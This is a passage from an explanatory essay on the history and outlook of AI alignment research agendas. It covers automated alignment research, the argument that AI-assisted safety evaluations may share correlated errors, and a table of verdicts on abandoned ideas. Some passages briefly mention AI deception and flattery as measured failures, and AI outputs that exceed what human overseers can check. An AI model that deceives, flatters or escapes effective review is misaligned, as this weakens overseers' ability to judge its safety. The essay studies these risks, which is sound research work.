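Resolution's founders think automation has made this a good time to return to theory. AI agents have been able to run experiments since coding agents improved in late 2025. By mid-2026 AI was also settling open problems in mathematics. For example, it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

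They also argue that theory makes it easier to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress. Suppose AI agents produce 100 ideas, of which five are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Only 19% of the ideas that pass will be good. If researchers also require a mathematical argument that is equally reliable, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, 52% of the ideas that pass both tests will be good.

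Someone still has to decide what to prove, though, and Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They think current models lack the judgement of the best researchers. This is a particular problem for agent foundations, where much of the work is deciding what words like "agent" and "trust" should mean. Research on heuristic arguments may benefit sooner, because it has already produced precise conjectures for an AI to attempt.

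Automation also makes experiments cheaper. In August 2026 Anthropic tested AI agents as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. If agents improve fastest on problems that can be scored, automation could draw more effort towards legible research.

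One of the most detailed arguments for caution comes from people who went on to join Resolution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, with Irving and Jacob Pfau among the co-authors) argues that using each generation of AI to help people judge whether the next is safe could fail disastrously, even if no AI tries to sabotage the plan. The plan depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test of honesty on today's model implies about a much more capable one.

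People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people don't notice. AI can also make errors that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as revealing a test's purpose to the model by putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file. Copies of the same model will tend to make the same errors. AI systems may also produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

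Shared errors can make a large body of evidence weaker than it looks. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, there may be a 5% chance that all ten are wrong. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

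Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions as another of these tasks, so AI may be a poor judge of which ideas to abandon. Clark describes a benchmark that includes a simple version of this choice, in which an agent has to recognise a dead end after five failed rounds of adjusting a model's settings. The best system scored 68% on the benchmark as a whole. Recognising a dead end in a research agenda is much harder, because years of failure may mean only that the right tools don't exist yet.

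Debate and amplification were meant to help people check work of this kind. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that neither has a good way to combine many uncertain judgements whose errors are related. Resolution therefore hopes to use automated research to improve methods it may need before it can fully trust that research. Its founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

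Jan Leike is more hopeful, and thinks automated alignment research may be possible before anyone solves the problem of hard fuzzy tasks. *Alignment is not solved* reports that his group made little progress on these tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025.

Automation strengthens the case for keeping a team on a doubtful idea by making a revival more likely, but it may also weaken that case by making a restart cheaper, because AI can work through the old papers. If the chance of revival in the first example rose from 10% to 30% and the restart cost fell from $40 million to $10 million, the expected saving from keeping a team would fall from $4 million to $3 million. The restart cost would fall much less if the important knowledge was never written down. Outsiders can't use AI to revive MIRI's 2017 programme, for example, because they don't have the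 results.

### Verdicts on the cases

Coherent extrapolated volition has the least documented ending of the ten ideas listed at the start. According to a participant in the discussion of Ngo's history, by 2016 MIRI was moving away from the idea of an AI that would carry out humanity's wishes in general, and hoped instead to build one that would perform a single task important enough to make the world safer. MIRI had not discovered that the older proposal could not work, but the change was reasonable because nobody knew how to give an AI even a simple goal reliably.

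In the table, "reasonable then" refers to the field as a whole unless the entry names someone. Confidence is low where the evidence is private or nobody has tried the alternative. The table includes debate and heuristic explanations for comparison, although researchers have not abandoned them.

| Case | Main cause | Reasonable then? | How it looks now | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | MIRI chose a more limited aim | Yes | Sound; simpler goals are still hard to instil | Low |
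| Proofs of goal stability | Lack of progress | Yes, for most researchers | Worth a few people; partial results continue | Medium |
| Utility indifference, 2015 formula | Refutation | Yes | Sound; newer designs use indifference differently | High |
| Impact measures | Their champion lost confidence, then language models drew attention away | Yes | Partly premature; AI agents now cause side effects | Medium |
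| Assistance games | Displacement by RLHF | Yes, for companies | Premature; assistants still misjudge what users want | Medium |
| Iterated amplification | Its champion found an objection and nobody replaced him | Yes, for Christiano | Possibly premature; Resolution is interested again | Low |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Lack of progress | Yes, given MIRI's forecasts | Impossible for outsiders to judge | Low |
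| MIRI's agent foundations team | Leaders' pessimism, which ended the funding | Yes for MIRI, no for the field | Premature; a small team was cheap to keep | Medium |
| Sparse autoencoders as the main route to understanding models | Negative experiments | Yes, though the tests came late | Sound; they remain useful for exploration | High |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation at OpenAI | Loss of leaders and company support | Doubtful; no result required it | Unclear; others continue the work | Low |
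| Debate | Not abandoned, though some early researchers left | Continuing was reasonable | Promising in theory, unproven in training | Medium |
| Heuristic explanations | Not abandoned | Continuing was reasonable | Too early to judge | Low |
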